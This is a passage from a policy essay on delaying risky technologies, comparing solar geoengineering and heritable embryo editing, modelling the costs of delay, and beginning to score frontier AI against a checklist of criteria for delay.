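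A taboo of this kind depends on prestige, so a prestigious enough scientist can break it almost alone, as Crutzen did without needing money or a change in the law.

Outdoor experiments remained off limits for much longer. British researchers planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a balloon, but gave up in 2012, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent. In an experiment called SCoPEx, a Harvard team wanted to release a tiny quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 it tried to test the balloon in northern Sweden without releasing anything, but called off the flight after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. Harvard announced in 2024 that it would not proceed with the experiment, after years of controversy over governance and consent (Young, 2026,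 *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

According to AI Impacts, most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and the reports they wrote for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) didn't recommend experiments. Government funders seem to have relied on those reports. Because nobody had tested the technology outdoors, large countries were then unwilling to use it.

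Harvard's programme had rich private donors, so money was not its main problem. A university experiment needs the goodwill of colleagues, advisory committees and the people who live nearby, but a start-up can do without most of it.

### The non-use proposal and the state bans

In January 2022 a group of academics proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering, and hundreds of others have signed their open letter. They asked governments to make five promises:

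- to give no public money for developing the technology
- to allow no outdoor experiments on their territory
- to grant no patents on it
- not to deploy it, even if someone else developed it
- to oppose it as a policy option in international bodies, including the IPCC.

In 2010, the members of the UN biodiversity convention, which the United States has not joined, adopted a nonbinding decision asking countries to hold off on large-scale geoengineering. African environment ministers supported a non-use agreement for solar geoengineering in 2023, but governments have not adopted one.

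Several American states have banned solar geoengineering. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to change the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison. Some of the support came from people who believe that the trails behind ordinary aircraft contain secret chemicals, so these laws are poor evidence of careful thought about solar geoengineering. The bans also have limited effect because winds in the stratosphere carry particles around the world within weeks. A company could launch from another state or country and still dim the sunlight over Florida.

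### Two ways to find a customer

Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, sends up balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells the public "Cooling Credits", each supposed to offset some warming. Its founder, Luke Iseman, sees no need to wait for permission. "Nobody asked me whether I wanted to have runaway climate change," he says in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*.

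A buyer of a Cooling Credit gets almost none of the cooling, so the credit is effectively a donation, which is a weak basis for a business. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. The company's balloons are far too small to affect the climate, and their main effect so far has been political. Mexico announced a ban on solar geoengineering experiments in January 2023, after Iseman launched balloons there.

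Stardust Solutions wants to sell to governments. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, two of whom had done nuclear physics for their government. Young reports that it has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round in October 2025 led by the climate investor Lowercarbon Capital. The Agnelli family's investment company, a major shareholder in Ferrari, is another backer. Stardust is registered in Delaware and based outside Tel Aviv. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm as it seeks rules for the technology and possible US government contracts.

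Stardust is developing its own reflective particles, along with ways to spread them from aircraft and monitor them. Sulphur dioxide is a cheap industrial chemical that anyone can buy, so a company that proved it worked would have little to sell. But a government that wanted to use Stardust's proprietary particles would have to get them from Stardust.

A rough calculation shows why investors might take the risk. Suppose that in ten years governments start a programme that earns Stardust a profit of $500 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those profits would be worth about $1.6 billion today. A $75 million investment would break even if the chance of success were a little under 5 per cent. If development cost $500 million, the chance would need to be about 30 per cent. The annual profit would be only 0.05 per cent of even the lowest estimate of the benefit, and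 a small share of one government's budget could cover it.

By the same calculation, the fourth promise in the non-use proposal looks more useful than the bans on releasing particles. If governments credibly promised not to buy for another ten years, the prospect would be worth about $630 million, and the chance of success needed to justify investing $75 million would rise to 12 per cent. But the promise depends on later governments keeping it, and investors may well expect some to change their minds after a hot decade.

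Stardust says it is doing research and development and has no plans to deploy anything itself. On 3 December 2026, co-founder Amyad Spector and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools needed for any decision on whether to deploy. They may be right, and a government could buy such tools long before it decided to cool the planet, which would make the tools an intermediate product.

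### Public money and a public conference

Governments have begun to pay as well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, is spending £56.8 million, about as much as Stardust has raised in total, on a programme to find out whether cooling methods could ever be "feasible, scalable, safe, and governable". Young notes that ARIA funds a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers can't answer with models. Australian researchers have sprayed seawater droplets to brighten the clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, hoping to protect the coral.

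In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. An initiative of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy organised the summit. Renaissance Philanthropy has also pledged not to fund mirror organisms, so it accepts restraint on some technologies but has judged climate intervention differently.

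Joshua Elliott, the non-profit's chief scientist, told Heatmap that the existing approach to climate change could no longer lead to a safe future, and called President Trump's second election a "nail in the coffin". The United Nations now acknowledges that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees is out of reach. People who rejected geoengineering when emission cuts looked likely to work now have less reason to reject it. Demand for geoengineering has risen even though the technology has barely changed.

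### Whether one country or billionaire could act alone

Economists call the risk of someone going ahead alone the free-driver effect. A free driver pays for something that everyone then has to live with, unlike a free rider, who lets others pay for something useful. LSE explains that if geoengineering is cheap enough, one nation or even one billionaire could change the planet's temperature. Other countries might then try to warm it again.

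The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's more reassuring finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. This seems right for private actors. A lasting programme would cost at least $1 billion a year, which is 13 times what Stardust has raised so far. It would need a fleet of specially designed high-altitude aircraft flying for decades from airfields that any air force could find. AI Impacts points out that aircraft are not getting cheaper nearly as fast as computers, so waiting won't make the programme much more affordable for a lone billionaire.

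Large states, by contrast, can afford the aircraft and defend the airfields. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering to gain a strategic edge, while the rules lag behind. If that continues, states may start to fund geoengineering for the same reason they fund weapons, even without a commercial market.

### The argument over research

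People who want to restrict research mostly fear what it will lead to. The economist Gernot Wagner worries in The Irish Times' *Solar geoengineering to cool the planet* that politicians will use geoengineering as an excuse to give up on other climate policies. In Worldcrunch's *Block The Sun! Make Some Mist!*, Katharine Ricke, who studies geoengineering, calls the anxiety about experiments "very well-founded" because each one may lead to another.

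Young reports that when Stardust announced its $60 million funding round, the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, criticised the company's plans, arguing that uneven effects around the world would create winners and losers. The group also warned of termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the programme stopped suddenly. Reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a war or an election stopped the flights after 50 years, the warming the particles had prevented could return within a decade or two, much faster than farmers or forests could adapt. Stopping a large programme may therefore be more dangerous than continuing it.

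Supporters of research reply that ignorance is dangerous too. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) complains that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly or should rule it out, and lists 45 research activities, chosen by working backwards from that decision. Korzekwa of AI Impacts finds the opposition partly circular, since people object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, and those objections have kept anyone from showing it. Smith, whose study of cooling only the poles was reported by SciTechDaily, called geoengineering "aspirin, not penicillin", and supporters don't generally see it as a cure.

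The worry about politicians is hard to assess. AI Impacts observes that countries' current climate efforts are not what a rational actor would choose, so nobody can predict how they would respond to a new option. Termination shock is a better objection, but only to large-scale use, since a balloon carrying a kilogram of particles can't cause it.

The best reason to restrict some research is that the people doing it may profit from a particular result. Scientists on a public grant can report that an idea is hopeless and apply for another grant, but a company that has raised $75 million from investors and has only one product has a strong reason to find that it works. Governments could treat the two differently by funding open experiments and rejecting safety evidence that developers keep secret.

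### The first edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in southern China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already safely keep the virus out of an embryo by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for little benefit.

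Editing an embryo is risky because the tool can cut DNA in the wrong place, or change some of the embryo's cells and miss others. Any mistake in the egg or sperm cells can pass to later generations. He Jiankui's own data suggested that the edits had not reproduced the natural variant that protects some people from HIV.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier and Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA moratorium. Under their proposal, no country would allow births from edited embryos for a fixed period, and each could then decide for itself. Governments never adopted it, but no one has credibly reported another edited birth since the third baby from He's experiment was born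 in 2019.

Heritable genome editing is cheap, unlike the fleet of aircraft needed for solar geoengineering. It takes a fertility clinic, a skilled embryologist and the editing tool CRISPR, which laboratories adopted within a few years of its invention in 2012. Many people could already pay for it in 2018, so there was no delay window left. Since then, law, disapproval and fear of harming a child have held it back.

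### The American budget rider

The United States has never passed a permanent law against heritable editing. Since December 2015, Congress has instead attached a condition, or rider, to the annual bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Advisory Board (2019), the rider stops the agency from considering clinical trials that use embryos with deliberate heritable genetic changes.

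A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application that involves a heritable change, and prevents the application from taking effect. The 30 days therefore never start, however strong the application is. The Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres Dr Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, written in support of the rider in 2015, stresses that the rider does not affect gene therapy for people already born.

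The rider lasts only a year at a time, so it lapses if the next bill leaves it out. This nearly happened in 2019, months after He's announcement, when Sanford Bishop, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, dropped it from the draft bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Bishop had been torn, and that his colleague Nita Lowey thought the rider ruled out every case regardless of its merits. The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* recounts that the full committee restored it two weeks later with support from both parties. Bishop accepted it as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health law could act.

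They still haven't done so. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed the rider again in June 2026, as Section 734 of the funding bill for fiscal 2027. This temporary measure has lasted 11 years, longer than Bush's limits on stem cell funding, partly because a member of Congress who wanted to end it would have to argue publicly for edited babies.

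*The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) says the rider brought the United States closer to most other developed countries. The rider probably caused almost no delay to embryo editing in its early years, since no American company was ready to apply. But it also blocks mitochondrial replacement, or "three-parent IVF", which parents did want. In this treatment, doctors combine the parents' DNA with an egg from a donor so that the mother doesn't pass on faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported eight births.

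That treatment also provides the best evidence of leakage. The rider slowed American clinics in general, but John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, found a way around it. In 2016 he announced that a baby had been born after his team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The next year the FDA warned him that neither the procedure nor the export of such embryos was lawful, and told him to stop advertising the procedure.

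### The companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members make gene and cell therapies for people already born. A scandal over edited babies could frighten patients and regulators away from those treatments, and most of the members would lose nothing under a moratorium. It is encouraging that an industry asked for a restriction, but the companies most likely to break it did not join the call.

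Several start-ups appeared at about the same time. Preventive, a San Francisco company run by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, announced nearly $30 million in funding in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It also reported that the company had looked at working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will establish whether editing is safe before anyone tries to start a pregnancy. Another company, Bootstrap Bio, has shown interest in improving healthy children as well as preventing disease, and has considered Honduras as a base.

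Cathy Tie co-founded a third company, Manhattan Genomics, in 2025 and now runs Origin Genomics in New York. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin is testing its technology on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

The medical market for heritable genome editing is small. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing several IVF embryos and choosing a healthy one. Editing would help the rare couples whose embryos would all have the disease, such as two parents with cystic fibrosis. A company that serves only these couples will struggle to repay its investors. Parents who want a taller or cleverer child, or one less likely to get heart disease, would be a much larger market, so companies have a commercial incentive to pursue the uses that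 worry people most. However, these traits depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, and nobody can safely make that many changes to an embryo today.

In late 2026, privately funded laboratories in most American states may edit embryos as long as nobody uses them to start a pregnancy. By 2020, about 75 countries had prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and no country expressly allowed them, but many had no clear rule. Scientific societies' calls for a moratorium have no legal force.

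### What changed first

| | Solar geoengineering | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays now | Venture investors, donors and a few governments | Wealthy technology investors |
| What a company would sell | Particles, aircraft systems and monitoring, to governments | Edited embryos, to prospective parents |
| What changed first | Norms, when Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, followed by demand as hopes of cutting emissions faded | Cost, when CRISPR arrived in 2012, followed by private funding |
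| What the next step costs | Billions of dollars a year for real cooling | Probably tens of millions for a first trial |
| What still binds a private developer | A few state bans, and the need for a government buyer | The budget rider, and national bans in many countries |

Few laws restrict solar geoengineering, but it is still too expensive for any start-up to carry out, so its future depends mainly on whether a large government becomes a customer. A company could afford heritable editing with money it has already raised, and although many laws forbid it, the company would need only one clinic in one permissive country. On present evidence, an edited baby is therefore likely to come sooner than a serious attempt to cool the planet.

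Falling costs would have given poor warning of private investment in both cases, though they were the obvious thing to watch. Geoengineering attracted investors without getting much cheaper. Editing was already cheap several years before large investments arrived, and those came after doctors had treated patients successfully with gene editing. In May 2025, for example, doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby's rare liver disease with an editing therapy made specially for him. That result came from ordinary medicine, which a selective policy would not have tried to slow.

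### Signs that a delay is about to fail

The founding of a start-up is a weak warning sign and usually a false alarm. Make Sunsets has attracted much attention but is running out of money, and the Raëlians' cloning company never produced a verified clone. The Arctic Ice Project, which wanted to spread reflective glass beads on sea ice, ended its research over environmental and practical concerns.

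A company is more worrying when it can pay for the next necessary step without anyone else's approval. Preventive may be close to that point, but Stardust is not. A company that identifies a buyer with a large budget, as Stardust has, deserves more attention than one that hopes for donations. A company that finds something to sell in the meantime also deserves more attention, because it can survive for years while it waits for the law or public opinion to change.

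Companies also reveal their expectations by how they spend money. Lobbying for a legal route, or looking for a country with looser laws, makes sense only if they think they may soon have something to use. These signs won't reveal a secret state programme, but those from companies are public fairly early, because lobbyists in Washington have to register and founders looking for investors tend to talk about their plans.

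The last sign may come too late for governments to act on it. Many people found in vitro fertilisation repugnant at first, but opposition weakened after a healthy girl was born that way in 1978. If a company announces a healthy edited baby whose parents had no other way to avoid a fatal disease, the news may change more minds than lobbying could. He Jiankui's experiment didn't have this effect because it was secret, reckless and medically unnecessary. A better-prepared company could avoid all three mistakes. Governments that want the delay to last would therefore need firmer rules before that birth, while a permanent law is still uncontroversial.

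## What delay costs and how long it should last

Some technologies that the world badly needs also have little private benefit. A company that develops a malaria vaccine has to sell it mainly to people and governments with little money, so it expects to earn little, however many lives the vaccine saves. The first malaria vaccine took more than 30 years to develop and relied heavily on charitable funding. An analyst who applied the checklist to it in 1990 would have rated it an excellent candidate for delay, because it had few paying customers, no products to sell during development, a distant and uncertain payoff, and a dependence on outside funding.

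The worked example about private incentives has the same problem. No firm would develop that $100 billion technology if it could keep only 2 per cent of the benefit. But after allowing for the 15-year wait, the development cost and the four-in-five chance of failure, the project is worth more than $4 billion to society today, so the government should pay for it if the technology is harmless.

### Judging harm separately

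Supporters of selective delay can reply that private return only indicates how easy a technology would be to delay. To decide whether to delay it, they need a separate estimate of its net social value, or the benefits to everyone minus the expected harm.

| | Positive net social value | Negative net social value |
|---|---|---|
| **High private return** | Leave it to the market (most consumer goods) | Delay is justified but difficult (leaded petrol) |
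| **Low private return** | Subsidise it (a malaria vaccine) | Delay is justified and fairly easy (mirror bacteria) |

Leaded petrol made money for decades while it polluted the air. Governments eventually pushed drivers towards unleaded petrol (Gans 2024, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*), but only after the harm was clear.

The reply is sound, but it depends on judging harm correctly, and mistakes about unprofitable technologies are especially likely to last. If a government wrongly restricts a profitable product, the manufacturer will hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight the restriction, but people who die because a malaria vaccine was wrongly delayed will probably never know they could have had one. Governments should therefore ask for strong evidence of severe, irreversible harm before delaying a technology, even when the delay would be easy. That harm can be hard to judge. Solar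 geoengineering, for example, has a low private return, but people who have studied it for years still disagree about whether its net social value is positive.

### When another year of waiting stops being worthwhile

Even a justified delay can go on too long. Imagine a technology that would bring society $2 billion a year. If people started using it today, there would be a 10 per cent chance of an accident costing $200 billion, so the expected harm is $20 billion. Each year of preparation, such as developing vaccines or detectors, removes a fifth of the remaining expected harm.

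| Year of waiting | Benefit lost | Fall in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2 billion | $4.00 billion |
| Second | $2 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Third | $2 billion | $2.56 billion |
| Fourth | $2 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Fifth | $2 billion | $1.64 billion |

Society should wait four years, which would leave it $3.8 billion better off than no delay would. A fifth year would cost more than it saves. A ten-year delay would leave society about $2 billion worse off than no delay, because it would give up $20 billion of benefits to avoid less than $18 billion of harm.

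The best length of delay depends heavily on the technology's benefit. If the technology were worth only $100 million a year, society should wait 17 years. The best length also depends on how quickly society prepares. If each year of delay removed only a twentieth of the expected harm, the first year would save $1 billion and cost $2 billion, so even a short delay would be a mistake. If nobody works on protection during a delay, it postpones the harm without reducing it.

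For simplicity, the example ignores discounting and treats the harm as a single event. It also assumes that the numbers are known, which they rarely are for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Slowing all of science or one field

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs the costs and benefits of a one-year pause in all of science. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, worried about a coming "time of perils", when advances in biology would let small groups make deadly new viruses. A pause would delay that danger by a year, but also delay a year's improvement in health and income.

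Clancy starts with a parent who must decide whether to pause science for the sake of a child and a future grandchild. Let U be the value of one lifetime, and d the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. Without the pause, the child faces one more dangerous year, at a cost of dU. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the full cost is 2dU. The benefits of science take decades to spread around the world, so only the grandchild enjoys them. Clancy estimates that a year of science makes a lifetime 0.125 per cent better through higher income and 0.261 per cent better through longer life. The costs and benefits are equal when

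2dU = (0.00125 + 0.00261)U

This gives a break-even d of about 0.2 per cent a year. Clancy's fuller models give 0.13 to 0.15 per cent, which is a little worse than repeating the 2021 COVID-19 death toll every year.

Clancy estimated the actual danger from a tournament in which biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a good record at short-term forecasting) debated the risks of the coming century. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of 0.0021 per cent a year, and the experts' imply 0.0385 per cent. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even level, so pausing science would do more harm than good.

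Including the risk of human extinction can reverse this result. The experts' answers imply a risk of about 1 in 4,400 a year during the time of perils. At that risk, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. With the superforecasters' estimate of about 1 in 600,000, the future would have to be worth roughly 20,000 to 90,000 such years to justify a pause. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower risks. But only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so it is hard to say which group is right.

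Clancy's result depends on giving up the benefits of all science, but selective delay gives up far less. Suppose one field provides 1 per cent of the benefits, and delaying it alone would put off the danger by a full year. The break-even risk in the parent's calculation then falls a hundredfold, to about 0.002 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate is slightly above that level, and the experts' is 20 times as high. Few fields will fit this description, but a good argument against slowing science in general can fail for one dangerous part of it. Clancy also treats areas with unusually obvious risks, such as gain-of-function research, as exceptions.

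Clancy describes two situations in which even a well-aimed delay might fail. Scientists may already have published the dangerous knowledge, so that people only need better tools to use it. Or the same research may eventually provide the cure, so faster progress could shorten the dangerous period. Scientists respond quickly to a crisis, and about 5 per cent of papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. A selective policy can allow for this by slowing the creation of new pathogens while leaving vaccine research alone.

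### Waiting to find out

During a delay, people may also find out whether the danger is real. Several economists have modelled this with AI in mind, and their advice differs largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may cause a disaster, after which some industries can't go back to the old technology. In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, people's estimate of that chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

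The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage. If output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology and 2 per cent with the old, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the harm grows with its power, and because a short wait matters less when the benefits keep growing quickly. Firms left to themselves would adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the harm.

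These long waits depend on the damage being partly irreversible. In the example, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up after a disaster, and the damage is one to five times the industry's output. If every industry could switch back, there would be no reason to wait.

We learn little about a technology just by delaying it. If nobody made a mirror organism for twenty years, the absence of a disaster would be no evidence about the risks of mirror life. During such a halt, scientists have to learn from safe experiments, such as testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

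Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using a technology. Suppose a technology does $15 million of harm, its present version brings $10 million of benefits, and an improved version would bring $20 million. A ban on research is the worst policy, because people keep using the present version at a net loss of $5 million. A ban on use prevents that loss but removes the incentive to develop the improved version. A tax of $15 million stops people from using the present version and still rewards anyone who can improve it. Making users liable for harm works at least as well as the tax, because they also have to consider harm that nobody has proved yet.

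This ranking assumes that the harmful technology is already in use and that further progress can make it worthwhile, so it may not count against selective delay, which often works by stopping research. A research ban doesn't leave a harmful version on the market if nobody has built the technology yet. If the harm were $50 million, neither version would be worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger when harm is very large. Liability is also a weak deterrent to a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

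Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or gains too much from success. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case outcome by capping the technology's scale and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. A firm that would go too fast has to stop at the cap. A firm that stays below it has probably seen something worrying or is waiting for news, and in the model its caution also benefits society. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

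Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a similar rule works when the extra time also lets people reduce the harm, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. They give no figures for how fast a technology should grow. Their approach is most useful when a small version is harmless, as with a balloon carrying a kilogram of reflective particles. A single mirror bacterium might multiply without limit, so the only safe cap may be zero.

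### Von Neumann's objection

Selective delay assumes that governments can slow one technology without slowing the rest. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that they could not, because technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping one would require stopping all technological progress. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was the effort to keep military science apart from open science, which he thought succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within about a decade. He also thought that banning technology went against the whole spirit of the industrial age.

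Selective delay needs to last only a limited time, while von Neumann's claim is about the long run, though he was right that technologies share tools, such as DNA sequencing. Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders found delays of a few years, and the best delay in the worked example above was four years. Clancy similarly argues that several years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society.

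Some products can be regulated separately even if they share tools. For example, a rule can distinguish mirror molecules from mirror organisms, though the mirror ribosome is a harder case.

In the same essay, von Neumann expected a decade of large-scale industrial effort to make nuclear reactors far more economical. Instead, regulation and public opposition helped keep them expensive in the United States. He had found it hard to imagine an industrial society restraining a technology in this way. He advised making small, correct decisions from year to year, which is compatible with temporary, regularly reviewed delays.

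### Catch-up after a halt

Progress may be unusually fast after a halt ends, which would make the delay shorter than the halt. Suppose a project needs 15 more years of work when a ten-year halt begins. If researchers later resume at their old speed, the technology arrives ten years late. If they work twice as fast until they have caught up, they finish seven and a half years after the halt ends, and the technology arrives two and a half years late. With the same catch-up, a project that needed 30 more years of work would arrive on time.

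Catch-up can also make the technology's arrival more dangerous, because people would have less time to get used to each new capability, and safety researchers less time to study it, before the next one appeared.

One worry about halting AI development is that computers will keep improving in the meantime, allowing a sudden leap when the halt ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar leaps in other technologies and found them uncommon. Land speed records showed some catch-up, but it didn't last, and few people were working on them.

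A reader of AI Impacts suggested that a technology's chance of catching up after a halt depends on its bottleneck. For many technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops during a halt. Catch-up is more likely when the bottleneck is something that other people keep making cheaper, as may be true of computing power. By this reasoning, nuclear power should catch up slowly, while mirror life might catch up quickly because neighbouring fields will keep improving the tools it needs.

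The history is only mildly reassuring, because few technologies have gone through a clear halt and restart while their main input became much cheaper. A government can reduce the danger by lifting a halt in stages, for example allowing small experiments first and larger ones after another review. It should also make sure protective work is finished before the halt ends, since there may be little time for it afterwards.

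### Restrictions that outlive their reasons

A halt can also last long after it has stopped being useful. For more than 50 years, the American ban on supersonic flight over land limited speed rather than noise, so a quieter supersonic aircraft would still have been banned.

The technologies that are easiest to delay, those with little private benefit, are also the ones that governments are most likely to delay for too long. Few people have a reason to campaign for their release, and officials, much like members of medical ethics boards, may have little to gain from relaxing a rule. When a technology is profitable, companies press for the delay to end early, perhaps before anyone has dealt with the danger.

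Governments can plan for this when they start a delay, by choosing a fixed end date, a review date or a condition for release.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Work resumes | The date may come before the protection is ready | A task of known length, such as writing safety rules |
| Review date | Usually, the halt continues | Officials may renew it out of habit | A danger that researchers are still investigating |
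| Release condition | The halt continues | Nobody may be able to meet the condition, or agree that someone has | Severe harm that nobody could reverse |

A fixed end date forces supporters of a restriction to make their case again. Acemoglu and Lensman show that barring a new technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date can be better than leaving firms alone. In their model, though, people learn simply because time passes, while a real date chosen in advance may have little to do with when a vaccine is ready. Companies can also prepare for the date by raising money and designing equipment, which makes catch-up more likely. And a fixed date doesn't guarantee that the restriction will end, since Congress has renewed its one-year rider on embryo editing for 11 years.

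Review dates are more flexible, but they work only if the reviewers look at the evidence afresh. It would help to require them to publish their reasons and estimate what would be lost through another period of delay. Reviews also have to be frequent, because one held every ten years could easily come too late to respond to a sudden change, such as the collapse in sequencing costs after 2007.

A release condition ties the delay most closely to its purpose, provided that people can tell when it has been met. The proposed American limit on sonic booms is a good condition because engineers can measure the pressure at ground level. The condition in the appeal against mirror life is convincing evidence that it would not pose severe risks, which leaves much more room for argument. Some conditions are impossible to meet because only the forbidden experiments could produce the necessary evidence,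 a complaint that critics make about the restrictions on geoengineering research.

Gans notes that a regulator who has banned a technology's use may be tempted to lift the ban if researchers improve the technology enough. Developers who expect this have a reason to keep working on it. This may be good when the harm is moderate, but the decision to lift a ban on a catastrophic technology should depend on evidence that it is safe, not on how useful it has become.

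Whether a restriction should expire by default depends on whether ending it too early would be worse than ending it too late. A restriction on a useful technology with limited risks should expire unless officials can justify renewing it. A halt on mirror organisms should continue until someone meets a published condition, because ending it too early could be irreversible, while ending it late would do little harm. During the halt, reviewers who neither raised the alarm nor stand to profit should check every two or three years whether the condition still makes sense and whether anyone is doing the experiments needed to meet it.

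## How artificial intelligence measures up to the criteria

Frontier artificial intelligence, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, scores badly on the checklist. It fully meets none of the eight criteria, while the Manhattan Project met five and still went ahead.

| Criterion | Score in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costly, visible facilities | Partly | The leading models need huge data centres, but any given capability soon gets cheaper |
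| Little demand | No | Businesses, consumers and armies all want it |
| One organisation can stop the work | No | Rival companies in the United States and China would carry on |
| Long road to an uncertain payoff | No | A new model can start earning money soon after its training ends |
| No saleable intermediate product | No | Companies sell each model while they build the next |
| Dependence on public money | No | Customers and private investors pay for most of it |
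| Available substitutes | Partly | Existing models could do much of the work if a halt applied only to stronger ones |
| Separable from wanted research | Partly | A rule can single out the largest training runs, but ordinary software research also drives progress |

### Money and military value

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is more than consumers worldwide spent on generative AI in all of 2025. In November the company's sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

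These sales are of intermediate products developed on the way to more powerful systems. Revenue covered about 97 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs for the quarter, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Investors expect much more, as the company's initial public offering valued it at over $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. Anthropic would still owe this money if a halt reduced its income. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. All five companies, their lenders and their suppliers now have reasons to oppose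 a restriction.

Some investors are getting nervous. Technology shares fell sharply in late October because company results showed enormous spending without a clear return. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, AI progress might slow without any policy. But customers would still want existing models, and companies would still want to improve them.

Nobody can reliably estimate how much AI's military uses are worth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a state might use a sudden acceleration in AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might attack first. The large military powers have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, so governments would probably keep paying for AI even if the commercial market collapsed.

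### How long the expense protects anyone

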